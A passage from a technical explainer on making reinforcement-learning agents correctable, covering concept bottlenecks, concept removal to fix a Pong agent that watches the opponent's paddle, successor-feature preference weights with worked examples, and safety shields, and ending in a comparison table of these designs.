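| MiniGrid | 87% |
| CartPole | 40% |
| Pong | 4% |
| Boxing | 0.5% |

Having the right concepts makes overrides far more useful in some tasks but hardly matters in others. These percentages do not show how much the overrides themselves helped, but *LICORICE* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Randomly changing a fifth of the concept labels significantly reduced the reward, which rose again as simulated users corrected more of the labels.

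A bottleneck with too few or inaccurate concepts can lower an agent's performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, Raman and colleagues' CartPole agent could not score above 38 with two concepts, or above 43 when the concepts were 85% accurate. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, it reached 77. The MiniGrid agent reached 93 with 95% accuracy, but that accuracy was not enough for near-optimal play in Pong. However, *Prism* (2026) found no measurable loss from adding a bottleneck to an agent that plays Go.

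An override can also have large side effects, because many decisions may depend on one concept. In the Go experiment, replacing the moves associated with one concept with random legal ones cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%, although that concept was active in only 15.4% of states. For most other concepts, the drop was less than five percentage points. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) tested permanent overrides on agents that fight as a team. Forcing a concept to stay either on or off could lower the win rate, although each test had only ten episodes.

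A person who overrides a concept by setting it to "true" may still have to decide how strongly to assert it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a common design in which the next layer receives a number z, and the concept's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A probability of 90% means z is about 2.2, and 99% means z is about 4.6, but no finite z gives a probability of 100%.

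Overrides, like activation edits, last only as long as someone keeps applying them. For a lasting correction, a developer can remove a misleading concept and retrain the agent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this method on a fault they discovered in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary agents scored well but could not catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent.

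This is the same kind of fault as in CoinRun, because in normal play the agent earns the same reward whether it watches the ball or the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues' agents choose actions from concepts such as the distance between two objects. Removing the concepts that involve the opponent's position forced the agent to use the ball, which corrected the fault without new training levels. But the researchers gave the agents a ready-made description of the objects on the screen, and this correction only works if no remaining concept reveals the opponent's position.

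### Successor features

Successor features are useful when an agent predicts the consequences of its actions well but has the wrong preferences. The designer first chooses measurable features of each step, such as coins collected and contacts with lava. A list of weights w gives the reward for each feature:

r = φ·w

Here φ is the list of feature values for the step, and φ·w means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. These weights are preferences that a person can set, unlike the weights inside a network. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the expected discounted sum of each feature after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. As *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains, the value of the action is then

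Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Suppose going right leads to 3 coins and 1 contact with lava, so ψ = (3, 1), and going left leads to 2 coins and no lava, so ψ = (2, 0).

| Preferences w | Value of right | Value of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): coins count, lava doesn't | 3 | 2 | right |
| (1, −2): each contact with lava costs 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | left |

Changing one number corrects the choice from the next step on, without retraining. The size of the change needed is also easy to see, since the policy chooses left whenever the penalty for touching lava is greater than 1.

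The new choice can be wrong if the predictions are wrong. If the agent had wrongly learned that going right leads to 0.4 contacts with lava, the value of going right would be 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and the agent would still go right. Nobody would have noticed this error before the correction, because lava did not affect the agent's choices while its weight was 0.

A more basic limit is that ψ describes the future under the old policy. In the original corridor, let the two features be "this step ends at x = 4" and "this step ends at x = 0", counting steps into the wall, and suppose the old policy always goes right. Changing w from (1, 0) to (0, 1) should send the agent to the left-hand end. At x = 0 and x = 1 it does go left, because that step ends at x = 0. At x = 2, however, it has no reason to prefer left. Both actions have a value of 0, because after one step left the old policy would go right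 and never reach x = 0.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) addresses this with generalised policy improvement. The agent stores ψ for several policies, calculates each action's value under each policy, and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose one stored policy always goes left. Once it reaches x = 0, it stays there and earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. At x = 2, going left is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the agent goes left. With exact predictions, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy under the new preferences. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) reports that the approach produces good policies on new tasks almost instantly. But someone has to train the additional policies,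 and those policies have to include behaviour useful for the correction.

The designer also has to choose the features beforehand. If the new danger is thin ice and none of the features relate to ice, w has no entry for it and the agent has never learned to predict it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that some performance guarantees remain when the features cannot express the new reward exactly, but the agent still can't avoid ice on purpose.

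### Shielding

A shield is a program, separate from the policy, that blocks unsafe actions. In Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second kind works with a finished policy and needs no access to its weights.

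A shield differs from a simple rule such as "if x = 1, go left" because a program works out which actions to block. The developer supplies a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The program assumes the environment always produces the worst outcome the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and permits only actions certain to keep the agent in these states.

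One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and once the valve opens it must stay open for three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and reach the limit, so the shield blocks opening it above 93. The shield also forces the valve open in time to keep the tank from running dry. The program computed this shield in less than a second.

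Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. These agents were all still learning, so the experiments don't measure how much a shield would disturb a finished policy trained without one.

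The safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the tank's real inflow were 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102. Building the model can also take a lot of work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically, but only for a particular family of grid worlds whose rules are already built into the software.

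The shield does not change what the policy has learned. If the corridor has a hole at x = 2, a shield can block "right" at x = 1, but g(1) is still 0.4, so the agent would walk into the hole without the shield. With the shield, an agent that starts at x = 0 ends up in the same endless loop as after the table edit, which is safe but useless. More training with a penalty for blocked actions may make the policy prefer them less, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

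### Comparing the designs

The table applies the four requirements for a good correction to each design.

| Design | How it fixes the fault | Side effects | New situations | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or logic rules | Change a test or rule | Confined to states the edited rule covers | The rule applies wherever its condition holds | Proof possible with a model of the environment |
| Concept bottleneck | Override or remove a concept | Can affect every decision that uses the concept | Depends on recognising the concept | A person can compare concepts with the scene |
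| Successor features | Change a preference | Can affect every state where the feature matters | Depends on predictions made for old policies | Arithmetic is easy to check, predictions are not |
| Shield | Block or replace an action | The agent may get stuck or lose reward | Safe wherever the model is correct | Proof possible, relative to the model |

Trees and rules come closest to meeting all four requirements, but mainly on small tasks with well-described inputs. Shields work better with large policies because their size depends on the safety requirement and the model, not the network. For example, the Seaquest agent learned from screen images, but its shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

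Those three numbers came directly from the game's simulator. On a real machine, a sensor or another trained network would have to supply them. The door rules and the Pong concepts also depend on a separate component to identify the relevant objects. If that component is faulty, an editor still has to correct it by retraining or by one of the direct methods.

A developer with a finished network can still adopt any of these designs. VIPER copies the network, a concept-based policy can learn to imitate it, and a new network can learn ψ from its behaviour. All three require more training and new tests. A shield that replaces unsafe actions requires no training, but someone has to supply the model.
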